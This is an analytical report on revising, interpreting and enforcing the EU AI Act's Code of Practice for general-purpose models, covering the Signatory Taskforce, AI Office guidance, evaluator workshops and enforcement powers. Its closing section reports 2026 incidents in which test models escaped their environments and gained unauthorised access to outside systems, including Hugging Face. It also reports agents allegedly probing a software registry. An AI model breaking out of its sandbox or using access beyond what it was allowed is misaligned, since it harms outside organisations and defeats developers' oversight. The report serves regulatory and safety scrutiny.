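A revision also has to stay within the Act. The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the final Code that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. To impose an entirely new duty on developers, legislators would have to amend the Act. In less clear cases, a company could object that a new measure goes beyond the Act, as companies did during the drafting.

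### How often the Code should change

The chairs were already considering revision when they wrote the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025. They wanted the AI Office to be able to update the Code rapidly, but with commitments specific enough for companies to know what to do. One way to do both was to refer companies to sources that others keep up to date, such as incident databases, risk registers and AI Office guidance. The chairs also expected that some models, such as those used in AI agents, might later need their own measures.

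An earlier draft included an appendix advising the AI Office on how to review the Code and update it, both regularly and in emergencies. The British trade association techUK (2025) took this as an acknowledgement that the Code would have to evolve with the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, welcomed the advice. The final Chapter does not include the appendix.

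In July 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs returned to the subject in their statement accompanying the European Commission's text of the Chapter. They asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code, and noted that they had recommended one before. It would have four parts:

- reviews and updates at regular intervals, "such as every 2 years";
- a process that takes in the views of stakeholders and independent experts but need not be as thorough as the first nine months of drafting;
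- emergency updates that could take effect immediately, "only in very rare and exceptional cases";
- continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as circumstances change.

They wanted the mechanism to cover at least the Safety and Security Chapter, and ideally the whole Code. Revising only that Chapter would not affect the many signatories that have no model with systemic risk.

The Commission took up only part of this. According to its questions-and-answers page, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. CADE's summary of the adequacy opinion of 1 August 2025 gives the same interval. The Commission writes only that the Office "may propose" a lighter process, and it kept that wording when it last updated the page on 20 July 2026. The page does not provide for emergency updates.

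The chairs asked for regular reviews and regular updates of the Code. The Commission promises a review, after which the AI Office "may facilitate" formal updates. The AI Office could therefore read two years of Model Reports, conclude that the Code still works, and leave the text unchanged.

The Commission gives three reasons for updating the Code: technological developments, changes in the risk landscape, and experience with applying the Act. The preamble to the third draft mentioned advances in technology, emerging standards, societal changes and new systemic risks, but not experience. The Commission therefore recognises what companies and the AI Office learn from working under the Code as a reason to change it, but it does so only on a web page, which it can edit at any time.

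The Code has no binding review schedule. Article 56(6) requires the Commission and the Board to monitor and evaluate codes "regularly" but sets no interval, and the promise of a two-year review is a statement of intent. The Commission hasn't specified when the two years begin. If they run from the Code's publication, the first review is due by July 2027.

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a revision of the Code. Its July 2026 questions and answers mention no revision under way, and in October 2026 it was still publishing guidance on how to interpret the July 2025 text.

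### What a revision means for signatories

A substantially revised Code would probably need a new adequacy assessment, although the Act does not address this directly. Under the amended Article 56(6), the Commission must assess whether codes cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. Its 2025 opinion covered the text of 10 July 2025. Recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, links providers' right to rely on a code to a finding that the code is adequate. (For the duties on systemic risk, the recital cites Article 54(2), on companies' representatives in the EU, which looks like a slip for Article 55(2).) A new assessment would be pointless if the AI Office only corrected a cross-reference, but the Act does not distinguish small changes from large ones.

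The Commission's handling of another code supports this reading. In June 2026 it published a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board formally assessed that code as adequate too. That code was new rather than a revision, so the parallel is incomplete.

A revised text does not bind existing signatories automatically. In its general FAQ, the European Commission says it will share any update with them and invite them to sign it. The third draft similarly allowed for updates "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign". None of the final Chapter's recitals repeats this clause, but because the Code is voluntary, an update still binds only those who sign it. A signatory may also withdraw at any time, and the FAQ mentions no notice period.

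The FAQ does not explain what happens to a company that neither signs the new version nor withdraws from the old one. For example, if a revision has added a fifth specified risk by 2028, one signatory might sign the new text, another might withdraw, and a third might do neither and keep its 2025 signature, which is the case the FAQ leaves out.

Company A has to assess the fifth risk for every model the Chapter covers. Company C has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The FAQ suggests that companies like C compare their own measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. If the Commission expects a comparison with the current version of the Code, C will have to explain how it deals with the fifth risk, even though it has made no commitments under the Code.

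B's position is the least certain. It could argue that the Commission found the 2025 text adequate and has never withdrawn that finding. The Commission could respond by reassessing the old text, which the 2025 opinion allows for, according to CADE's summary. If it found the old text inadequate, B would be in much the same position as C. Otherwise, two versions of the Code could be in use at once, and the AI Office would have to supervise companies against different texts.

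The right to refuse gives companies some influence over any revision, as it did over the first Code. In 2025 the Commission needed signatures for the Code to have much effect, and a company that refused lost little beyond the promise of simpler supervision. Signatories have since organised their risk management around the Code, and one that left would have to justify the same work to the AI Office in another form. A single company's threat to leave is therefore less convincing now. A joint refusal by several of the largest developers would still be a serious problem, because the Chapter mainly concerns a handful of companies.

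### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus changed only paragraph 6 of Article 56. Osborne Clarke's marked copy shows no changes to paragraph 8, on revision, or paragraph 9, on common rules.

The first change is that the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Previously the AI Office and the Board assessed adequacy together. Replacing the AI Office with the Commission makes little difference, because the Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission. The change to the Board's role matters more for a revision. In 2025 the Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, made its own assessment of the Code. It will only give an opinion on a revised version, and the Commission could still find the text adequate over the Board's objections.

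The second change removes the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure for carrying out an EU law. In July 2025, Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) still described such approval as the likely next step after the adequacy assessment.

Revision is simpler now that the Commission can no longer approve the Code by implementing act. If it had approved the 2025 text that way, it would probably have had to amend the act for each new version, with a committee vote every time. It can now assess a revised text and publish the result. However, it has also lost a means of extending a revised code to companies that do not want it.

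### Harmonised standards

The Code begins to lose its function once a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. The Commission requests a standard under Article 40 of the Act, and the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, draft and adopt it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, developers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the obligations it covers.

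Most European work on AI standards has concerned high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes software for selecting job applicants. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for those standards in 2023, and they are late. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union cites the delay as one reason for postponing the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same law requires the Commission to request further standards, but these are also for high-risk systems.

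Neither the Omnibus nor the Commission's questions and answers gives a date for standards on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, written while the Code was being drafted, gave their expected date as August 2027 or later. Given the delays to the standards for high-risk systems, a date after August 2027 is more realistic. If the standards do arrive that late, the Code will remain the main way of showing compliance past its first review.

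Standards can affect the Code before they replace it. Under Article 56(8), emerging standards are the main occasion for revising the Code, and the AI Office must help assess those available. The chairs wrote in the third draft that updates might be needed for a gradual transition to standards. For instance, if a draft European standard described a better way to report safety tests, the AI Office could have that method written into the Code a year or two before the standard was final. Companies would then get some practice with the method, and the standards bodies could correct it if it worked badly. Signatories also accept in Recital 4 of the Chapter that they may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, so a good standard could change what companies do even without a revision.

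It is less clear how experience under the Code would inform a standard. CEN and CENELEC do not receive Model Reports, and the AI Office must keep the confidential parts secret. The Office could share general findings, for example that most companies had misread the same measure, but Article 56 does not require it to.

### Common rules adopted by the Commission

Article 56(9) lets the Commission adopt common rules on the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. It would adopt them by implementing act, so member states would vote on the draft in committee. The rules would bind every provider, including Meta and others that refused to sign the Code.

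The first condition can no longer apply, because the chairs finished the Code three weeks before the August 2025 deadline. The second seems to remain open, because the date appears only in the first half of the sentence and the Commission has to keep evaluating codes after it first finds them adequate. On this reading, the Commission could reassess the Code in 2028, find that it no longer covers the obligations, and adopt common rules. A company could reply that the whole paragraph dealt with the August 2025 deadline and that the power has lapsed. It could add that the legislators put no date in Article 50(7), the parallel provision on codes for AI-generated content, and could have done the same here.

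The Commission would have strong reasons not to use this route for ordinary corrections. It would first have to declare the Code inadequate, even though it had endorsed the Code and the largest developers follow it. Signatories would then lose their recognised way of showing compliance, possibly months before the new rules were ready. The power is more useful as leverage if companies refuse a revision that the Act clearly requires, because the Commission could point out that the alternative is a binding text over which they would have less influence.

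### Predictability against speed

The chairs gave predictability as their reason for a fixed interval. Companies do need it, because some of the Code's measures take a long time to put in place. The European Commission acknowledged this in its FAQ, citing the cybersecurity measures as an example. A company that had just reorganised its security could reasonably object if the AI Office changed the requirements six months later. Frequent changes would also make the Code harder to evaluate, since nobody can tell whether a measure works if it changes before companies have fully applied it.

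Another argument for waiting until 2027 is that a review that summer could draw on about a year of experience with companies that were supposed to be following the whole Code. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, and full enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. A review in 2026 would have drawn mostly on the period when companies were still preparing.

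How long companies wait for a new text depends partly on how long the revision takes. If the AI Office began in July 2027 and needed nine months, as the chairs did, the new text would appear in April 2028, almost three years after the first. In that time a company could send the AI Office five periodic updates of a Model Report, all under the original rules. A process half as long would produce a text by late November 2027. The chairs' proposal for a lighter process could therefore save more time than a somewhat shorter interval between reviews, while keeping the same predictable calendar for companies.

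A slow cycle matters less where a measure refers to the state of the art, or where guidance from the AI Office is enough. But only a new text could require more than five random samples, or add a fifth risk to the list, for all signatories. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit organisations, asked for regular updates in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It also wanted more help with identifying systemic risks and more detail on external evaluations. Guidance could supply much of both, so these two requests may not have to wait for a revision.

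The chairs' emergency updates would cover the remaining cases, but an update cannot "become effective immediately" for companies that first have to sign it. Signatories would need to agree in advance to accept certain urgent changes, perhaps for a few months until a normal revision, and the Code has no clause for this. Large companies might refuse to sign such a clause because they couldn't know what they were agreeing to. A narrower clause would be easier to accept. For example, it could let the AI Office add a risk to the list after a serious incident, but not prescribe how companies should reduce it.

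Someone would also have to notice the emergency, and in their July 2025 statement the chairs warned that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people who have done technical work on the most advanced models. The unit could also help with ordinary reviews by noticing when the Code was falling behind. The AI Office could then begin a review early, which the Commission's promise of a review "at least" every two years allows.

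## Guidance and the Signatory Taskforce between revisions

The AI Office may leave the text of the Code unchanged until 2027 or later, but it can change what the commitments require in practice by explaining how it interprets them. Signatories have agreed to follow this guidance when they interpret the Code. The guidance matters most for measures that require only what is "appropriate". For example, if the Office announced that studying how people use a released model is an appropriate form of monitoring, a company that did no such study would have to explain why.

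A company that disagrees with an interpretation in the guidance can refuse to follow it and challenge any resulting Commission fine in court. Few companies are likely to go that far over a detail.

Guidance can also protect companies. Under the EU principle of legitimate expectations, an authority that has given precise and unconditional assurances may have to honour them. A company that followed a clear written interpretation would therefore have a better defence than one that relied on a remark at a meeting.

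Apart from formal guidelines, interpretations of the Chapter can come from several places, none of which can bind a company.

| Source | Who takes part | Status in law |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Signatories, with the AI Office in the chair | No basis in the Act, no power to decide |
| Report on Commitment 8 | The Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office | Not binding |
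| Workshops on outside evaluators | Experts selected by the AI Office after a public call | Not binding |
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Advisory body under Article 68 of the Act, which can also send the AI Office formal alerts about risky models under Article 90 |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society and academics | Advisory body under Article 67 of the Act |

### How the Taskforce works

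According to the European Commission, the signatories established the Signatory Taskforce "to facilitate a coherent application of the Code". It first met on 30 January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members, the news service MLex reported (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). A document called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and list of members.

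BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* summarises the Taskforce's rules. The AI Office calls a meeting at least once a year, on its own initiative or at members' request. Members exchange views on how to apply the commitments and discuss new research and evidence. They may comment on guidance documents, and the Office can tell them what it expects as a regulator. The Taskforce may also gather views from third parties. The Office has pledged to register the meetings.

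The Taskforce's members get their influence from regular access to the AI Office, which writes the guidance and supervises them. The Taskforce cannot amend the Code, issue guidance or rule on whether a company complies.

Any company that signs the Code can join the Signatory Taskforce, whether or not the Chapter applies to it, and most signatories have. Meta cannot join because it refused to sign.

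### Forecasts and harmful manipulation: the March meeting

Measure 1.1 requires each company to forecast when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The Taskforce discussed these forecasts on 27 March 2026. They are difficult to make well, and a company can't solve every part of the problem alone. Each company defines its own tiers, so two forecasts may be about different events. Company A's next tier for cyber offence might begin when a model can break into well-protected systems without help, and Company B's when a model can guide a beginner through a simple attack. If both forecast "mid-2027", the AI Office still doesn't know whose model will be more dangerous.

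A forecast also reveals commercial plans, because the date depends on how much computing power the company intends to buy and what it will train. Competition law restricts the exchange of such plans between competitors.

The AI Office also cannot judge a forecaster from one result. If a company puts the chance of reaching the next tier by December 2027 at 70%, either outcome is compatible with a good forecast. A company that makes one forecast for each of the four specified risks provides only four results. Five such companies would provide 20, and if every forecast put the chance at 70%, about 14 should come true.

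Joint forecasting, which the Taskforce has discussed, could help with all of this. Companies would have to agree on which event to forecast, such as a model reaching a certain score on a shared test. They could send their estimates to the AI Office, which could combine them without showing any company its competitors' figures. But if companies relied on one forecast and it was wrong, they would all be unprepared, so the Office would still need to see the separate estimates.

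The Commission does not appear to have published guidance on these forecasts since the March meeting. The Chapter already allowed joint forecasts in July 2025, so the discussion has not visibly changed the duty. It may have changed how companies carry it out, but outsiders cannot check because the full Frameworks are confidential. If the AI Office published a common format for forecasts and companies then used it in their public summaries, that would be much better evidence that a difficulty raised by signatories had led to a new expectation.

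The March meeting also dealt with harmful manipulation, which is hard to test before release because the harm may appear only across a large population, while a typical experiment measures how a conversation affects a few hundred volunteers. If a model changes the mind of one person in 200, that is 50,000 people among ten million users, but only about two in a study of 400, too few to distinguish from chance.

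### Real use and competitors' models: the July meeting

Information about real use can help with risks like this one. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways for companies to analyse how their models are used after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The results can complement pre-release tests and inform risk assessments. For example, a company might find hundreds of accounts using its model to write messages for the same fraud, which a laboratory study would not have shown.

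Measure 3.5 of the Chapter requires "appropriate" monitoring after release. The presentation did not make usage analysis compulsory, but a company that has usage data will find it harder to justify ignoring it. A developer that lets people download its model has little of this data, and privacy law limits how far any developer can examine users' conversations.

The same meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, a more contentious subject. Such a clause in a company's Framework allows the company to relax its own rules if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model. The argument is that one more such model adds little to the existing risk. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the level of safety for all. The AI Office told signatories they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

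It is unclear whether this made the Code stricter or looser. A company that had planned to invoke its clause whenever a competitor moved first now has reason not to. But the AI Office seems to have accepted that a Framework can include such clauses, and a critic could argue that a risk does not become acceptable just because someone else has taken it.

CADE's two accounts of the meeting also differ on what the clauses allow. In the first, a company might advance its models' capabilities in response to a competitor. In the other, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, it might change its safety approach. A company could do either without the other, for instance by training a more capable model and keeping every safeguard. Neither account explains what counts as exceptional or how the signatories replied.

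Signatories ended the meeting by discussing how to organise future ones. They met four times in less than six months, far more often than the rules require, but the Commission does not appear to have reported a fifth meeting by early December 2026.

### The report on Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a report on internal responsibility for risk, which is a different kind of guidance because anyone can read it. The report mainly discusses how to interpret Commitment 8 and what companies should do first to fulfil it. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which covers how to divide up the four jobs in risk management, because that measure most needed clarification.

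The legal analysis follows the usual methods for interpreting EU law. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related laws, and then the purpose of the provision. It also applies the general principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter of which favours interpretations that give a rule practical effect.

A company might want the executive who manages cyber risk to also assure the board that the risk is under control. Even if the wording allowed this, the purpose would count against it, because the executive would be checking their own work. Proportionality might favour some flexibility for a company with 40 employees, but *effet utile* would rule out an arrangement with no independent check.

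The report then compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the analysis to set priorities for all three measures, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It gives less attention to the other two measures, which cover resources (such as staff, money, information and computing power) and a healthy risk culture.

A company could depart from the checklist without breaching the Code, but it would be wise to have a reason ready. Signatories may not have to interpret Commitment 8 in line with the report, because the preamble refers to AI Office guidance, whereas the Commission describes this document as a report that answers a research question.

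The report makes the commitment more specific, which helps companies that did not know where to begin. However, its method draws on law and other industries, and the Commission's summary does not mention companies' Frameworks or the difficulties signatories had in their first year. The report is therefore weak evidence that experience under the Code has influenced how the Code is interpreted.

### Workshops on outside evaluators

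The AI Office has worked more openly on who may test models. After a public call, it selected 20 organisations experienced in evaluating models, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission, the Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and managerial independence, and raised some concerns. The Office replied at the workshop and in a report it published 14 weeks later. It says the report reflects its current views, which may change as the field develops.

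The scoring system could greatly affect how many companies need an external evaluation, because the Chapter excuses a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Suppose 12 organisations can test for biological risk, but only four meet stricter criteria, and all four are fully booked. The criteria would make each evaluation more reliable, but more companies could use the exemption. The Office could avoid this by setting a moderate minimum score and using higher scores to show which evaluators are better.

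The next workshop, planned for January 2027, concerns embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, describes these as evaluations in which independent outsiders get "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office asked for views on how long evaluators should stay, when a company may delay or redact their findings, and what evaluators should be able to see, including models the company uses only internally. It will choose participants based on written proposals and send them a combined document to comment on before the workshop.

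Two proposals from September 2026 suggest what the Office may hear. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. It also recommends embedding several organisations and letting them publish their disagreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The assessments would begin with how companies monitor their own AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether models are aligned with their developers' intentions. Two of the paper's eight authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, had been vice-chairs for the Chapter.

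The Office wants participants to discuss the "current state of the art" in embedded evaluations. The Chapter requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art. If experts and the Office concluded that some risks can only be assessed properly from inside a company, signatories might therefore have to allow such access under the present text. A company could object that the Chapter's duty is to evaluate models, while an embedded evaluator also examines how the company works. The objection is weaker for loss of control, where the risk depends partly on the permissions and supervision that a company gives its own agents. For now, the workshop is only a consultation and creates no duties.

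### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The Act also provides for advice from a Scientific Panel whose members do not work for the signatories. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They took up their posts in June 2026 and serve in a personal capacity. At their second regular meeting, on 23 November, they began planning work on evaluations and on risks, including all four of the Chapter's specified risks, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents.

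The panel could check technical claims that companies make in the Taskforce. For example, if signatories argued that no reliable test for manipulation existed, the AI Office could ask the panel whether that was true. But the panel had barely started work by the end of 2026, and it plans its work in close cooperation with the Office.

The Advisory Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Office proposed topics for advice, and members discussed AI companions and AI agents. Work on agents could be relevant to the Chapter, but the Forum has no role in applying the Code comparable to the Taskforce's, so it is not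 a civil society counterpart to the Taskforce.

### Whether the Taskforce should be confidential

A company is more likely to admit that a safeguard has failed, or that it doesn't know how to make a forecast, if the admission won't be made public. Some of the details would also help attackers if published. In joint meetings, every member hears the same answer, which private conversations between the AI Office and each company don't ensure. Those conversations would probably take place anyway, and a registered meeting with a public list of members is easier to scrutinise. The Taskforce can also discuss a problem within weeks, long before a revision.

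However, the companies are helping to interpret their own duties. Best practice depends on what providers accept, and most of those providers meet in the Taskforce. If they agreed there that a cheap form of monitoring was good enough, their agreement would be evidence that it was "appropriate". The AI Office might resist, but it depends on the same companies for much of its knowledge. Martino Lena made a similar point about enforcement in general, arguing that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and two other organisations objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

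These criticisms do not show that signatories have used the Taskforce to weaken the Code. On marginal-risk clauses, the AI Office urged signatories to show restraint. But outsiders who know only the Office's conclusion cannot tell whether it began with a stricter position, so the suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss. The provider workshops during the drafting raised a similar problem, although the drafts at least showed what had changed.

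The Office's public consultations partly address this problem. Under the Taskforce's rules, members' comments on guidance do not replace a formal consultation, so outsiders can still object to a draft. But signatories may have already influenced that draft. Consultations also cover documents, so they would not cover an interpretation that the Office gives only at a meeting, like the one on marginal-risk clauses.

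Fuller minutes would solve much of this problem without opening the meetings. The AI Office could publish signatories' questions and its answers, leaving out company names and dangerous details. It did something similar after the July workshop, when it answered the evaluators' concerns in writing. Companies that did not attend could then follow the same interpretation, and researchers could point out any errors in it.

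## Enforcement and the safety incidents of 2026

In the Taskforce, the AI Office mostly learns what companies choose to tell it. Since August 2026, it has also had the legal powers, as a supervisor, to demand documents, test models and compare what a company promised with what it did. A series of incidents that began that May gave it reason to use them.

### The cooperative first year

For the first year after August 2025, the Commission could not enforce Article 55. The AI Office offered signatories help and assumed good faith while they were still implementing the Code. It could ask for documents but could not penalise a refusal. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

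Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, called the supervision in this period "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw it from the companies' side. A lenient year makes it easier to improve rules, because companies can admit, without risking a fine, that a measure doesn't work. But the Commission does not appear to have published what it learned this way.

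### The powers in force since 2 August 2026

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Request steps to comply with the Act, safeguards against a serious systemic risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
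| Fines (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so its maximum is €15 million.

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can require access to the source code of a model it is evaluating, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. This access can go beyond what the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would trace the work of the Commission's testers, which makes it harder for the company to find out what they are testing.

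If the Commission uses an outside expert, it must consider whether that expert had a contract with a provider in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could rule out many of the best-qualified evaluators, since they often work for providers. The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

The Commission can use its investigative powers without opening formal proceedings, but it must open them to impose a fine. In formal proceedings, it sends the company preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond before deciding. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. In urgent cases with a risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

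All these powers apply equally to signatories and non-signatories. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code. With a non-signatory like Meta, it first has to establish what the company does instead of following the Code. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but the Article does not specify how. A company that had kept most of its commitments could ask for a lower fine, and the Commission could treat a broken commitment as an aggravating factor.

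### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent outsiders to test them, and how they monitor them after release. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported more than 30 recipients. Mätzler reported that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

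The Office could use the answers to find weaknesses in the Code, because it put similar questions to many companies at the same time. If eight out of ten companies reported that their outside testers had less than a week, for example, the Office would have good reason to set a minimum testing period in the next version of the Code, or at least in guidance. It has not published the answers or a summary of them.

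Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but said they were not enough to enforce the Act. Mätzler noted that the Office had also launched a complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The chairs had asked for such a whistleblower channel in July 2025.

### Reporting serious incidents under Commitment 9

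Commitment 9 turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or the removal of the model's weights by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
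| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the initial report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. In that report, the company describes the harm, the events that led to it and what the company has done in response so far. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company submits a final report, which includes an analysis of the causes.

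Suppose a company learns on 1 February 2027 that its model took part in a serious cyber-attack. The initial report is due by 6 February. If the company submits it that day, an update is due by 6 March. If it resolves the incident on 15 March, the final report is due by 14 May.

The Code's cybersecurity category goes beyond the Act's own list. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, infringed fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that has none of these results may not count under the Act, but signatories have agreed to report it if it is serious. Neither this category nor the Code's fixed deadlines apply to companies that haven't signed.

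Companies have an incentive to interpret "serious" narrowly. To weaken that incentive, the drafters included a recital stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission repeats this in its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Chapter also covers near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that a company must use information about near misses when it identifies risks, reviews its Framework, or updates a Model Report. The company also includes related near misses when it reports a serious incident, but it does not have to report a near miss to the AI Office separately.

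### The incidents, and what OpenAI reported

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

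Two other OpenAI cases became public later. In one, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers revealed the case in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. In the other case, OpenAI agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

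| OpenAI incident | Did OpenAI file a report with the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes |
| RubyGems | No, according to a Commission spokesperson |
| German-language website | Accounts differ |

The table follows Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September. The spokesperson confirmed in that article that the Office knew about RubyGems but had received no formal report. According to the same article, OpenAI did not report the German website case either, but Hennis, a consultant, had written ten days earlier that the Commission had confirmed a report on it. Euractiv is the better source because its reporter had questioned the Commission and wrote later.

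Soares wrote that the Act required a report on RubyGems, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. As Euractiv pointed out, the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, and OpenAI may be applying a fairly narrow interpretation. If the agents only retrieved public information, it is hard to find serious harm of any kind. If they attacked the registry, the case is closer to the Code's five-day category, though a failed attack might still be only a near miss.

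Herbosch (2026), a member of the Scientific Panel, argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case shows a more specific gap in Commitment 9. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later accepted that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

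Until the models harmed someone, these were at most near misses. If the Chapter applied to the test, OpenAI may have had to reassess its Framework, but it did not have to tell the AI Office. If companies had been required to report any unauthorised escape from a test environment within 15 days, the Office would have learned of the first one by about mid-June, weeks before OpenAI's disclosure in July.

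The AI Office might still have done nothing, since people with far more information looked at the June alert and let the test continue. Companies could send it so many minor reports that it missed the important ones. Requiring reports only when a model reaches an outside system without permission would reduce that problem. The Office could also compare reports from different companies. If three companies reported similar escapes within a few months, that would suggest a shared weakness in how they test.

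The Chapter's security rules also have a different emphasis, since Commitment 6 mainly aims to protect models from theft, whereas in these incidents the model was a danger to other people. Appendix 4 does list isolated environments for models, but among the defences against insiders and against models that copy themselves out of the company. Signatories have to address the wider danger as a loss-of-control risk, for which the Chapter lets them choose their own safeguards. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could require, and suggested that these might include restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

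### The Commission's questions and the planned investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

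It is not entirely clear how these requests relate to the August ones. On 9 October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the Office had asked developers of the most advanced models about three topics. The first was security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In Dublin five days later, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, which are also the August topics. Both speeches may therefore have described the August round, and the questions about specific breaches may have come later.

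As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly in December but perhaps not until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

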